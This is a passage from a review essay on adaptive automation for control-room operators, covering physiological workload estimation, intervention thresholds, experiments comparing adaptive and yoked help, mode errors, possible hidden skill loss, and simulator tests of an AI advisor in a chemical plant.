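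EEG from the same person changes over hours and days, and a random split hides this by placing neighbouring moments in both the training and the test data. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* cites work by Roy and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 60 to 50 per cent when they separated the two sets in time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all the operators handled a small coolant leak first and a large one after a rest, so some of the difference the model detected may have come from the passage of time instead of workload.

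A change of task can be worse still. Ke, Qi and colleagues (2014) report in *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* that earlier EEG classifiers failed completely on tasks similar to the ones they were trained on. Their own estimator transferred from a memory test to a multitask simulation after they selected signals that behaved consistently in both. An estimator in a control room would similarly have to transfer from training exercises to accidents that crews can't rehearse.

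### Personal baselines

Differences between people can defeat a trigger even when the sensor works perfectly. Suppose a system gives help when a workload index reaches 60, and overload adds 10 points to anyone's resting value:

| Operator | At rest | Overloaded | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | Never helps |
| B | 60 | 70 | Helps even at rest |

The index correctly registers the same 10-point rise in both operators, but the fixed threshold makes it useless for either. No other single threshold would work for both. At 50, it would detect A's overload, but B would still get help all the time. At 70, it would work for B but miss A's overload by an even wider margin.

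The usual remedy is to measure each operator's workload index at rest, as a personal baseline, and offer help when it rises by a set amount. If that amount is 8 points, an operator who rests at 40 gets help at 48, and one who rests at 60 gets it at 68. This still assumes that overload raises everyone's index by the same amount. If it raises a third operator's index by only 5 points, the system will miss that person's overload even if the baseline is accurate.

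Aricò and colleagues dealt with both problems by recording each student in three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic before the main test. Their software used these recordings to choose the most informative EEG signals for that student and to set a personal threshold. It then activated help significantly more often in the hard part of the test than in the easy part. But the software was calibrated shortly before the test, whereas an operator's next shift could be days later. *Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload* reports that classification worked very well when the gap between training and testing was short. It notes that the equipment set-up, the user's familiarity with the task and the user's physiology can all differ between sessions.

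A baseline can go out of date in several ways. In the same invented example, if fatigue raised operator A's resting value from 40 to 49 by the end of a night shift, the system would help A at rest, because 49 is above the personal threshold of 48. A fever could do the same from the start of the shift. Practice may have the opposite effect. If a task that once added 10 points now adds 6, the system will not help, which is right if A now finds the task easy but wrong if a new fault has made it hard again.

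Updating the baseline continuously creates a different problem. Suppose the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the current reading every ten minutes. When overload raises A's index from 40 to 50, the system gives help at once. After half an hour, the baseline has risen to 42.7. The index is then only 7.3 points above it, so the help stops although A is as overloaded as before. This kind of updating is most likely to hide long overloads and slow fatigue, and a designer can't easily avoid that without separate evidence of when the operator was well.

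### When the machine has misread the plant

A system can also compare what the operator does with what the situation requires. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Detection and Mitigation of Human Factor Errors* (Sethu, Kotla and colleagues, 2023) treats this "operation validation" as separate from monitoring the operator. This comparison seems more direct than reading brain signals, but the machine has to assess the plant correctly as well as the operator.

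*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses driving to analyse two cases. In case alpha, the person has not taken an action the situation requires, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply. In case beta, the person is taking an action that does not fit the situation, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. In a control room, alpha might be a crew that has not isolated a leaking steam generator, and beta a crew about to isolate the wrong one.

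The machine can respond with a warning or by acting itself. In case alpha, if its two judgements fail independently, the chance that a warning prevents the accident is

P(recognises the danger) × P(notices that the person has not acted) × P(person responds to the warning)

If the machine acts by itself, the last term drops out. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.80 for the three terms, a warning would prevent about 75 per cent of accidents and automatic action about 94 per cent. This is why Inagaki and Sheridan argue that a machine must sometimes have the authority to act without being asked.

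The same reasoning shows how the machine can wrongly find fault with the operator. When the situation is safe and the person is rightly doing nothing, the chance of a mistaken intervention is

P(sees danger where there is none) × P(notices that the person has not acted)

If the machine classifies 2 per cent of safe situations as dangerous, it will intervene wrongly in almost 2 per cent of them. Observing the operator more accurately does not help, because even a machine that did so perfectly would detect that they had done nothing and classify this as a failure. Since real faults are rare, these mistakes could easily outnumber the justified interventions, as false alarms outnumber real ones.

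The formula does not account for the fact that the machine and the crew in a control room often depend on the same instruments. At Halden, a false "closed" indicator misled seven crews, and it would presumably have misled a machine that used it too. Software built on the logic of the diagnostic chart at Palo Verde might have classified a correct response to the rupture as an error. Both are inferences from past events, but they suggest that when the operator and the machine disagree, the first step should be to check the instruments.

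In case beta, the machine has to work out what the driver intends early enough to stop a wrong action. It might do this from more frequent glances in the side mirror, for instance, but such guesses are less reliable than detecting a foot on the brake. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that one threshold for "unsafe" could suit everyone, because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk.

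People may also resent the intervention. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might be even less willing to accept a real one. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a softer form of protection in which the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can still turn it. A control-room equivalent might be an extra confirmation step, which would leave the final decision to the crew but slow down correct actions.

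### Delays and separate thresholds

Physiological signals fluctuate quickly, and O'Hara and Higgins warn that a measure hovering around its threshold could switch the automation every few seconds. They also cite research showing that operators often fail to notice when automation changes mode, so some of these switches could leave an operator mistaken about which tasks are automated.

Averaging over time smooths out fluctuations but causes delay. Zhang and colleagues' software analyses three seconds of EEG at a time and takes about 0.12 seconds to process it, so computing time is not the main source of delay. Aricò and colleagues averaged their index over 30 seconds, a period they chose with controllers and human-factors experts to keep the index responsive without switching too often. If an index jumps from 40 to 70 and stays there, a 30-second average takes 20 seconds to reach a threshold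 of 60. If the jump lasts only 15 seconds, the average peaks at 55 and does not reach the threshold, which is desirable if the cause was something brief and harmless, such as a sneeze. But a 20-second delay would use up a third of the minute that the US crews had to stop their coolant pumps.

Inagaki and Sheridan describe a similar trade-off when a machine judges the state of the plant. If it waits before giving a warning, it can collect more information and make fewer mistakes, but the person then has less time to respond. Waiting is less of a problem if the machine will act by itself.

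Another way to prevent rapid switching is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping help, which engineers call hysteresis. Suppose successive readings are 58, 61, 59, 62, 57, 61 and 49. With a single threshold of 60, the system switches six times. If it starts helping at 60 and stops only below 50, it switches twice, on at the second reading and off at the last.

The gap between the thresholds also has to allow for the effect of the help itself. Suppose heavy traffic raises a controller's index to 62 and the help lowers it to 56. If the help stops below 58, it will switch off while the traffic is still heavy, the index will climb back to 62, and the cycle will repeat. A lower threshold of 50 keeps the help on until the traffic eases, but the help may continue for some time after the operator has recovered. It would never stop for an operator whose resting index is above 50, so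 the lower threshold also needs to be set relative to each operator's baseline.

### Estimating situation awareness

An operator can be rested and calm, with a light workload, and still have the wrong idea of what the plant is doing. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) present a model intended to estimate situation awareness itself. They began with 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts reviewed each report and rated 11 performance shaping factors, such as training, teamwork, stress and the quality of the procedures.

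Chen and colleagues connected these factors in a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that represents how the probability of one condition depends on others and updates the probabilities step by step. Factors such as training stay fixed during a task, but stress and attention change, and the model estimates them from the skin's electrical conductance and pupil diameter. It then calculates the probability that the operator has adequate situation awareness. Some of the numbers in the network came from the reports and experiments, and others from experts' judgements of how much each factor matters.

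In a test of the model, 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, worked in small teams on a simulated steam generator tube rupture for about 25 minutes. The researchers paused the simulation twice to ask factual questions about the plant, such as whether the pressure was rising or falling. Afterwards, participants also rated their own awareness. Over the scenario, the model's estimate fell only from 0.778 to 0.762. It stayed within about 2 per cent of the scores on the factual questions, which Chen and colleagues regard as strong agreement.

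That agreement is weak evidence, because the scores hardly moved either:

| Stage | Model's estimate | Score on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.776 | 0.791 |
| Fault recognition | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Start of recovery | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Stabilisation | 0.762 | 0.778 |

Leaving the estimate at its starting value of 0.778 and ignoring all the sensors would have come closer to the scores, with an average error of about 0.7 per cent instead of 2. The model did reproduce the slight downward trend, but a fall of about one percentage point in a single scenario is very easy to match. The paper also gives scores for four stages but describes only two pauses, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

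Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the model's estimates and the participants' self-ratings (p = 0.385), and described the two as statistically equivalent. The test can't support that conclusion, because it used only 14 values and could have missed a considerable difference. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger.

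Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the self-ratings from the 11 factors. Its average error for overall awareness was about 14 per cent. When they extended the predictions over time, the error for the factors that change during a task was about 45 per cent. A real-time trigger would depend most on those factors. They acknowledge that the small data set may have led the network to fit peculiarities of these participants, and that the framework may not adapt well to scenarios it has not covered.

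They propose using the model to warn of falling awareness early enough for automation to step in. Matching a group's average is not enough for this, because the average can stay near 0.77 while one operator loses track of the accident completely. A more useful test would include scenarios in which only some operators misread the plant, like the complex tube rupture that half of the Halden crews failed to handle, and would measure how often the model identified those operators before they acted on their mistake.

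## Does automation that adapts to the operator improve performance?

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the experiments on adaptive automation and concluded that it generally improves task performance, although its effects on workload and situation awareness varied between experiments. They also concluded tentatively that it may help operators notice and deal with automation failures, but they found only one experiment that tested this directly.

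O'Hara and Higgins note that most participants in these experiments were students with little training, who worked on simplified desktop versions of tasks such as supervising drones or directing air traffic. There is especially little evidence from nuclear plants. The French utility EDF built a prototype, FITNESS, that let operators choose how much of each procedure to automate, but O'Hara and Higgins found no published test of it. They also point out that several experiments could not separate the effect of adapting the help from the effect of having help at all.

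### Better than what?

An experiment by Wilson and Russell (2007) illustrates that last problem. People supervised four simulated drones and picked out targets to bomb. When signals from their brain, heart and eyes indicated a high workload, the system slowed the task to give them more time and made messages about the drones' condition easier to reach. According to O'Hara and Higgins, performance was 50 per cent better than with no aid. But extra time would help almost anyone at any moment, so the result can't show that the timing of the help mattered.

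What an experiment can show depends on what the other participants get:

| Adaptive help compared with | What a better result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The help is useful | Whether constant help would do as well |
| The same help all the time | Help that comes and goes is better than constant help | Whether the timing has to fit the operator |
| The same help at times that fit someone else | Fitting the timing to the operator is worthwhile | Whether the result holds for other tasks and people |

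Several drone experiments compared adaptive help with constant help. Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) had people monitor several drones and analyse images from them. The system combined each person's results into one score, increased the automation when the score fell below one threshold and reduced it when the score rose above another. People analysed the images better with this adaptive automation than with a fixed degree of automation. They also did better on the other measures, but not all of those differences were statistically significant. In de Visser and Parasuraman (2011), people detected targets no better with adaptive help than with constant help, but they had better situation awareness, a lower workload and slightly more trust in the automation.

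These results favour varying the help, but the benefit could come from the variation itself. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) had six pilots do a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic on a fixed schedule. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) recount in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that the pilots tracked best when the task switched every 15 seconds rather than every 30 or 60. A later experiment with nine people found the same advantage but also a higher workload. A fixed schedule does not respond to the operator's state, so an adaptive system has to outperform one to justify its sensors.

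### The same help at someone else's times

A yoked control solves this problem. Each person in the control group gets the same sequence of help as a partner in the adaptive group, timed to the partner's state rather than their own. If the adaptive group does better, the difference can't be due to the amount of help or the number of changes.

Prinzel and colleagues ran such an experiment with 36 students in three groups of 12. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, and counted high tones among more frequent low ones. For the adaptive group, software calculated an index of mental engagement from the EEG:

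engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta is faster brain activity, at about 13 to 22 cycles a second. The software updated the index every two seconds, using the last 20 seconds of data, and compared it with the student's average during a five-minute rest. Each student in a second group had the same changes at the same times as a student in the first, and a third group had the same number of changes at random times.

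| Average | Adaptive | Yoked | Random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload rating | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

These averages understate the effect, because each combines two 16-minute trials with opposite rules. Under the sensible rule, the system took over the tracking when engagement rose above the resting average and gave it back when engagement fell. The other trial reversed this. The adaptive group's advantage came from the trial with the sensible rule. If the other two groups did about equally well in both trials, the published averages imply that the adaptive group's error was about 5 with the sensible rule and about 12 with the reversed one. With the sensible rule, the adaptive group also counted about 94 of the 96 high tones, compared with 87 in the yoked group.

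This is good evidence that timing can matter, but the task was very unlike control-room work. Taking back a joystick requires almost no understanding of what has happened in the meantime. Under the sensible rule, control switched between the person and the automation about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. Operators could not hand the diagnosis of a tube rupture back and forth that often.

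*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, found a different result with a busier task. Its 40 students did the tracking while also managing resources and watching for failures of another automated system. For half of the students, the tracking switched according to their own EEG. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students, so their tracking switched at the same times regardless of their own EEG. Adapting to the student's own EEG had no significant effect on any measure of performance. Students whose attitudes suggested that they were prone to complacency had better situation awareness when the tracking adapted to their own EEG, but that result comes from only part of the sample and needs repeating. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment would also have missed a moderate effect on performance.

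In the experiment closest to process control, Ting and colleagues (2010) had graduate students run a simulated cabin air system, keeping quantities such as oxygen, temperature and humidity within their normal ranges. Software chose among five degrees of automation based on the students' heart and brain signals. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the students performed better and felt less strain with this system than with one that responded only to errors. This suggests that help can be useful before performance slips. But the two systems may also have given different amounts of help, and the experiment had no yoked group to rule that out.

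### Giving the work back for a while

Adaptive automation can also return work to people who have too little to do. O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment on failures of the automation, and it used adaptive automation this way. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a simulated flight similar to the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency, this time for three half-hour sessions. An automatic system monitored the engines, and participants had to notice when it failed.

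In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, then the automation resumed. Members of a second group did the same, but only if they had been monitoring poorly. For everyone else the task stayed automated. All groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, both groups that had taken over the task caught significantly more failures than before. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66 per cent. Hypothetically, someone who had caught 30 failures in 100 would now catch 50.

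Everyone in the first group took over at the same time, whatever their state, so the result is better evidence for returning tasks to operators regularly than for sensing when they need them. The cause is also uncertain. Ten minutes of monitoring by hand may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or the change may simply have drawn their attention back to a neglected display. The experiment ran for at most another 40 minutes, so it can't show how often an operator would have to repeat the exercise over months of work.

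Some evidence from a simulated chemical plant supports the first explanation. Ryser (2003) trained one group of trainee operators mainly under manual control, another mainly with a high degree of automation, and a third with different degrees in different trials. The third group understood the automation's role best. The degree of automation changed only between trials, so again no one had to sense the operators' state.

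Handing tasks back to operators can make routine work worse. Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) had graduate students shut down a simulated nuclear reactor with different amounts of full automation, on a fixed schedule. More automation generally gave better performance and lower workload but poorer situation awareness. A plant that hands tasks back may therefore have to accept slightly worse routine performance to keep its operators aware of what is going on. When O'Hara and Higgins visited the reactor designer NuScale in 2016, the company planned to have operators periodically do some normally automated tasks by hand. A plant can schedule such practice for quiet periods without monitoring operators' brain activity.

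### Help with what?

The benefit also depends on which part of the task the system takes over. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested this with students in a simplified air traffic simulation. The students cleared aircraft to land and watched a separate gauge when they could spare the attention. If they neglected the gauge, the system took this as a sign of overload and automated one stage of the main task. It handed that stage back when they watched the gauge well again.

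The students benefited more when the system gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. A plausible reason is that a person who takes back a half-finished decision has to work out the reasoning behind it, but can just continue a simple action. The result suggests that an adaptive system in a control room could more safely collect the relevant readings for a busy operator than take over the diagnosis, though that is an inference from students landing simulated aircraft.

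Some evidence suggests that professionals can use adaptive help with decisions. Kaber and colleagues summarise a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and others in which experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft and suggested how to resolve them. The controllers worked without the tool, with it all the time, or with it only in heavy traffic. Their mental workload increased least in the last condition. Traffic triggered the tool, so it required no sensor on the controller. However, a smaller increase in workload does not mean that the controllers made better decisions.

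The newer air traffic experiment by Aricò and colleagues did use a sensor, and their students had a lower workload with the EEG-triggered help than without it. Because the experiment compared this help only with no help, it is stronger evidence that the sensor can operate in a realistic simulation than that the timing of the help improves the students' work.

Adaptive help that doesn't fit the task can raise the operator's workload. Taylor and colleagues (2013) had students drive a simulated ground robot, look for threats and notice changes on a map. Adaptive help that matched the mental demands of the task improved performance more than constant help did. Help that didn't match was much less effective and sometimes raised workload, apparently because it was distracting without being useful. Similarly, if a control room crew had conflicting pressure readings, a system that responded to their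 high workload by silencing minor alarms would reduce their work a little but wouldn't help them decide which reading to believe.

Changes in automation can also distract people when they are busiest. In a similar robot task, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that a higher degree of automation helped whatever the load, but switching between degrees harmed performance when the load was high. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had students play Tetris with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Turning the aid on or off disrupted their play, but the changes followed a schedule, so they may have come at bad moments.

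Short periods of automated help can take more of an operator's time than they save. Suppose that each change takes 5 seconds of the operator's attention and that the help saves 12 seconds of work a minute. Turning the help on and off again takes 10 seconds, so it has to stay on for at least 50 seconds to save that much time. If it changed every 14 seconds, it would never stay on long enough. A change in a real control room may take much more than 5 seconds of attention, but O'Hara and Higgins found no research that establishes how long a setting should last.

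### Who should decide?

Operators could avoid unexpected changes by controlling the automation themselves, which would make it adaptable rather than adaptive. Three experiments compared the two approaches. O'Hara and Higgins describe two, one on supervising several autonomous vehicles (Kidwell et al., 2012) and one on moving a robot arm (Li et al., 2013). Both compared changes commanded by the operator with changes triggered by performance. Li and colleagues also tested a combination, in which the system could make changes and the operator could override them. In the third, a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, students pressed a button to automate the tracking.

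| Experiment | Performance | Workload | Preference or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidwell and colleagues | Better when the operator decided | Higher when the operator decided | More confident when they decided |
| Li and colleagues (2013) | Generally best with the combination | Generally lowest with the combination | Preferred the combination, then the operator's command |
| Bailey and colleagues | No significant difference | Higher when the operator decided | Not compared |

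The results are more consistent for workload than for performance. Deciding when to automate is extra work, and Bailey and colleagues could measure its effect because they again used a yoked group. Students who controlled the automation managed their resources worse and reported a higher workload than partners who received the same help without asking. The design probably exaggerated this effect, because each button press gave only ten seconds of automation, so a full minute of help took six presses.

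Students who pressed the button more often also tracked less accurately, but this may be because those who were doing badly had more reason to ask for help. Using students from two separate experiments also weakens the comparison between the EEG system and the button.

Operators generally preferred to make the changes themselves. Participants in the robot-arm experiment said this gave them more control, and that changes triggered by their performance sometimes confused them. They still liked a combination of the two best, which suggests that people may accept changes made by a system if they can overrule them.

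Better controls can also make it easier for operators to delegate tasks to automation. With an interface called Playbook, the operator chooses one "play" to assign a set of tasks to the automation. In a control room, one command might hand over all the steps for isolating a steam generator. People who used Playbook to command simulated robots succeeded more often and finished faster than people whose interface offered only one level of control. According to O'Hara and Higgins, this advantage shrank as the number of robots increased.

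### Missed changes and bad moments

An operator who doesn't know what the automation is currently doing may do the wrong thing for good reasons. Human-factors researchers call this a mode error. Silva and Hansman (2015) studied aviation cases and distinguished three ways in which the pilots' understanding can diverge from the automation's actual mode. An adaptive system that sometimes controls the water level in a steam generator could produce all of them:

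| What goes wrong | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The automation changes and the operator does not notice | The system takes over the level while the operator keeps adjusting it | A display that makes the change obvious |
| The operator believes in a change that did not happen | The operator thinks the system has taken over, so nobody controls the level | Training and routine checks of the current mode |
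| The automation changes, but not in the way the operator thinks | The operator expects it to control the level and the pumps, but it controls only the pumps | An obvious display and routine checks |

Automation with a fixed role gives operators few opportunities for such errors. Adaptive automation creates a new opportunity with every change, and the operator may not have expected the change. In a crew, one operator can also change the setting without the others knowing. Crew members at Halden sometimes failed to take in a colleague's spoken report, so a small icon on a screen would be even easier to miss.

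A message about each change would help the operator but also interrupt them. This is a particular problem for a system that responds to overload, because it has to make and announce its changes when the operator has the least attention to spare. Delaying the changes until the operator is less busy would avoid the interruption but defeat the purpose of the help.

Some systems try to reduce interruptions. Dorneich and colleagues (2012) tested one on people leading a simulated platoon while receiving up to eight messages a minute. When heart and brain signals indicated a high workload, the system let urgent messages through and sent the rest to a computer as text. People did better on their most important tasks but knew less about the matters the system had set aside. In a control room, this would be worthwhile only if the system could tell which messages mattered, and at Marshall even the staff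 misjudged the most important one.

Another approach is to let the crew see and correct what the system has inferred. For a military helicopter, Miller and Funk (2001) designed a small display that showed which tasks an automated assistant had inferred the pilots were doing and which it was doing itself. The pilots could correct it if it was wrong. Eight pilots tried it in a realistic simulator, found it useful and rated their workload lower, but did not rate their performance higher. Afergan (2014) took a more cautious approach with a system for planning drone routes. It acted only when it had very high confidence in its estimate of the user's state, and it changed only parts of the display that the user had no reason to monitor. This avoids confusing the user but limits how much the system can help.

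### Could the help hide a loss of skill?

The experiments above measured performance over minutes or hours. Over years, a system that corrects weak performance might make operators weaker while hiding the decline. The argument is an inference that combines several findings, and the evidence for its premises varies:

1. The system steps in when operators perform poorly, and its help improves the result. The drone experiments by Calhoun and colleagues support this for simple tasks.
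2. The plant mainly sees the combined result of the operator and the system. This depends on what the plant records, but it is the normal situation unless someone tests the operators alone. The better overall scores of Skitka's aided students, for example, hid the events they missed.
3. Operators get less practice in the situations where the system steps in, and the skills they need there fade. The evidence for this is mixed, but stronger for thinking skills than for manual ones.
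4. If the system learns from records of past work, its own help distorts them. This follows directly if the records don't show what the operator would have done alone.
5. Operators learn that help arrives when they slow down, and so begin to wait for it. The trials above did not measure this. Research on complacency makes it plausible, since people check less when automation seems dependable.

Invented figures show how a decline could stay hidden. Suppose that operators would fail in 20 of every 100 difficult cases if they worked alone, and that the system prevents most of those failures. Over five years the operators get worse and the system gets better:

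| Per 100 difficult cases | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if operators worked alone | 20 | 40 |
| Share of these that the system prevents | 90% | 95% |
| Failures in the plant's records | 2 | 2 |

The records show no change, although the operators are twice as likely to fail without the system. If the system then breaks down, the number of failures rises from 2 to 40.

The same records could mislead software that learns from them. If the software did not account for its own interventions, it would estimate that operators fail in 2 per cent of difficult cases and might underestimate how much help they need. If operators have begun to wait for help, it could also learn to treat long pauses as normal and have more trouble recognising those that signal confusion.

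The premise that operators will wait for help is the least certain. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators strongly preferred to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. People who value control may try to act before the system does. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also did not become more careless, at least within two hours. But the argument does not depend entirely on this premise, because operators who never wait for help could still lose skills that the system rarely lets them use.

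The best reply is that adaptive automation should give operators more practice than the fixed automation it would replace. When workload is low, the system can hand tasks back, which O'Hara and Higgins expect to maintain manual skills. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* also lists maintaining skills among the benefits that earlier studies found. An experiment it cites, by Parasuraman and colleagues, supports part of this reply, because people became better at catching failures after doing the monitoring themselves. But the sessions totaled only 90 minutes, and the experiment did not test whether skills last.

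This reply is convincing when adaptive automation is compared with automation that never returns tasks to the operator, but less convincing for diagnosis, because practice in quiet periods does not include the conflicting readings and overlapping faults that troubled the crews at Halden. To maintain those skills, the plant would have to train operators on difficult cases in a simulator, with the automated help switched off.

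Such exercises would also reveal the decline that doesn't show in the plant's records. In the example, operators tested without help would fail in 40 of 100 cases in the fifth year, instead of 2. But a plant would need about 80 test cases in each of the two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 20 to 40 per cent. It would probably have to combine the results of all its crews to get that many, so one operator's decline could still go unnoticed.

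## What have tests of AI assistants in simulated control rooms found?

Most experiments on adaptive automation used fairly simple software and simplified tasks, such as keeping a circle on a cross. Newer systems diagnose faults in a simulated plant and recommend responses, which is much closer to control-room work. A European research programme led largely from Turin and Dublin has tested one such system in a simulated chemical plant.

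### One plant, four kinds of support

The main experiment had 92 participants, who ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe its design. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were PhD candidates or professors. They trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then handled three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, and each group had one more kind of support than the group before it:

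| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Comparing group 4 with group 3 therefore isolates the effect of the AI. Comparing group 4 with group 1 would have mixed that effect with the benefits of a better alarm list.

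In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to keep the pressure from falling too far. The third was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. During a flood of alarms, the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the cause.

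### How the AI produced its advice

The AI had two parts. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a network that links the plant's state, the available actions and how bad each outcome would be. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built it from expert knowledge, including the physical equations that govern the tank. It covered the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

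The diagram detected faults by checking whether the readings contradicted the control settings. In automatic mode, about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen should flow into the tank each hour, so a far lower flow meant that something was wrong. The software then checked whether a failed control valve would explain the readings. In the second fault it did not, so after ten seconds the software diagnosed a failure of the main nitrogen supply.

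To choose an action, the software calculated an expected value for each option:

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose leaving the valve on automatic has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the tank, which would cost $1 million, and manual control reduces the chance to 1 per cent. The expected loss is $200,000 on automatic and $10,000 under manual control, so the software recommends manual control.

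The diagram recommended ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the first fault. The second part of the AI then chose a precise value, such as 5.6. It had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software receives a reward for keeping the plant close to its target. If the value fell outside the diagram's range, the participant saw only the range. This check protects against a wildly wrong value from the second part, which is the hardest part of the AI to inspect, but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the range also depends on the diagnosis.

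### Faster on simple faults, little help in a flood

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared each group with the next, using simulator records for 87 of the participants. Colouring the alarms by priority made little difference in the first two faults, but in the alarm flood, significantly fewer people with coloured alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. Moving the procedures from paper to screen changed little in any of the faults.

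Adding the AI had a much clearer effect, but only in the first two faults:

| Fault | Significant differences with the AI | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened | No significant difference |
| Nitrogen supply | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, milder consequences | No significant difference |
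| Cooling fault with alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged | No significant difference |

The researchers made 34 comparisons between the groups with and without the AI. Chance alone would make about two of these significant, but 15 were, and 14 of the 15 came from the first two faults. The AI almost certainly helped these participants with simpler faults, mainly by making them faster. There is no evidence that fewer of them failed, though with 21 people in each group, the comparison would have missed even a drop in failures from 40 to 10 per cent roughly four times in ten.

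The AI helped least when operators had too much information, which is where its developers had hoped it would be particularly useful. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) offer a plausible reason in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. During the alarm flood, the recommended cooling setting kept changing abruptly, so participants had to keep entering new values while more alarms arrived. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software make such adjustments itself or leaving the problem to the operator. Everyone also met the faults in the same order, so tiredness may have made the last one harder.

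### Did people understand less?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the AI with 23 who didn't, and Abbas and colleagues report almost the same numbers. Both papers appear to re-analyse groups 3 and 4 of the main experiment, so their agreement is not a replication.

The two groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about their own situation awareness. The researchers also asked each participant three questions during every fault and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People with the AI scored significantly lower overall, doing worse on the first and third questions but not on the second.

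The comparison is flawed because the first two questions differed between the groups. People without the AI had to say which alarm needed checking first, and later why an alarm was active and what they intended to do, while the AI group answered questions about the AI's suggestion. Only the third question was the same for both groups, asking what participants expected to change in the plant after their intervention, and why. The AI group did worse on this question too, so the different wording probably doesn't explain the whole result. People who follow a short list of recommended steps may well learn less about what those steps do.

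Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness may decrease as operators become overly dependent on the guidance. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared two groups and did not follow anyone's growing dependence over time. Abbas and colleagues even found that people who accepted more of the AI's suggestions had higher awareness scores. But two of the three questions were about those suggestions, so anyone who paid attention to them had an advantage. (The abstract of that paper reports that awareness increased with the AI, but its detailed results and discussion report a decrease.)

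The evidence on workload is also weaker than the papers' summaries suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI can reduce workload, but the groups' overall ratings on a standard questionnaire did not differ significantly, and only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline significant in one test (p = 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.09).

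### Ignored, missed and misunderstood advice

The researchers' observations help explain why good advice did not always lead to good results. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others did not immediately notice its suggestions, or skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

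Some participants tried to follow the AI and the written procedure together. The AI shortened the procedure and adapted it to the current state of the plant, so the two did not match line by line. Participants sometimes thought the two conflicted, lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. In a real plant, the written procedure would normally have official approval but the AI's version might not, so an operator who noticed a difference would have good reason to hesitate.

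During the third fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to. An AI's advice to focus on one alarm might fail too, however good it was. Ordinary design flaws also caused errors. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because the two buttons were the same shade of blue.

Abbas and colleagues also looked closely at six people in the AI group. One had relied on the on-screen procedures and failed, but gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed its advice. The researchers think the first participant may have decided afterwards that the AI would have done better. Here too, a trust rating would have been a poor guide to behaviour.

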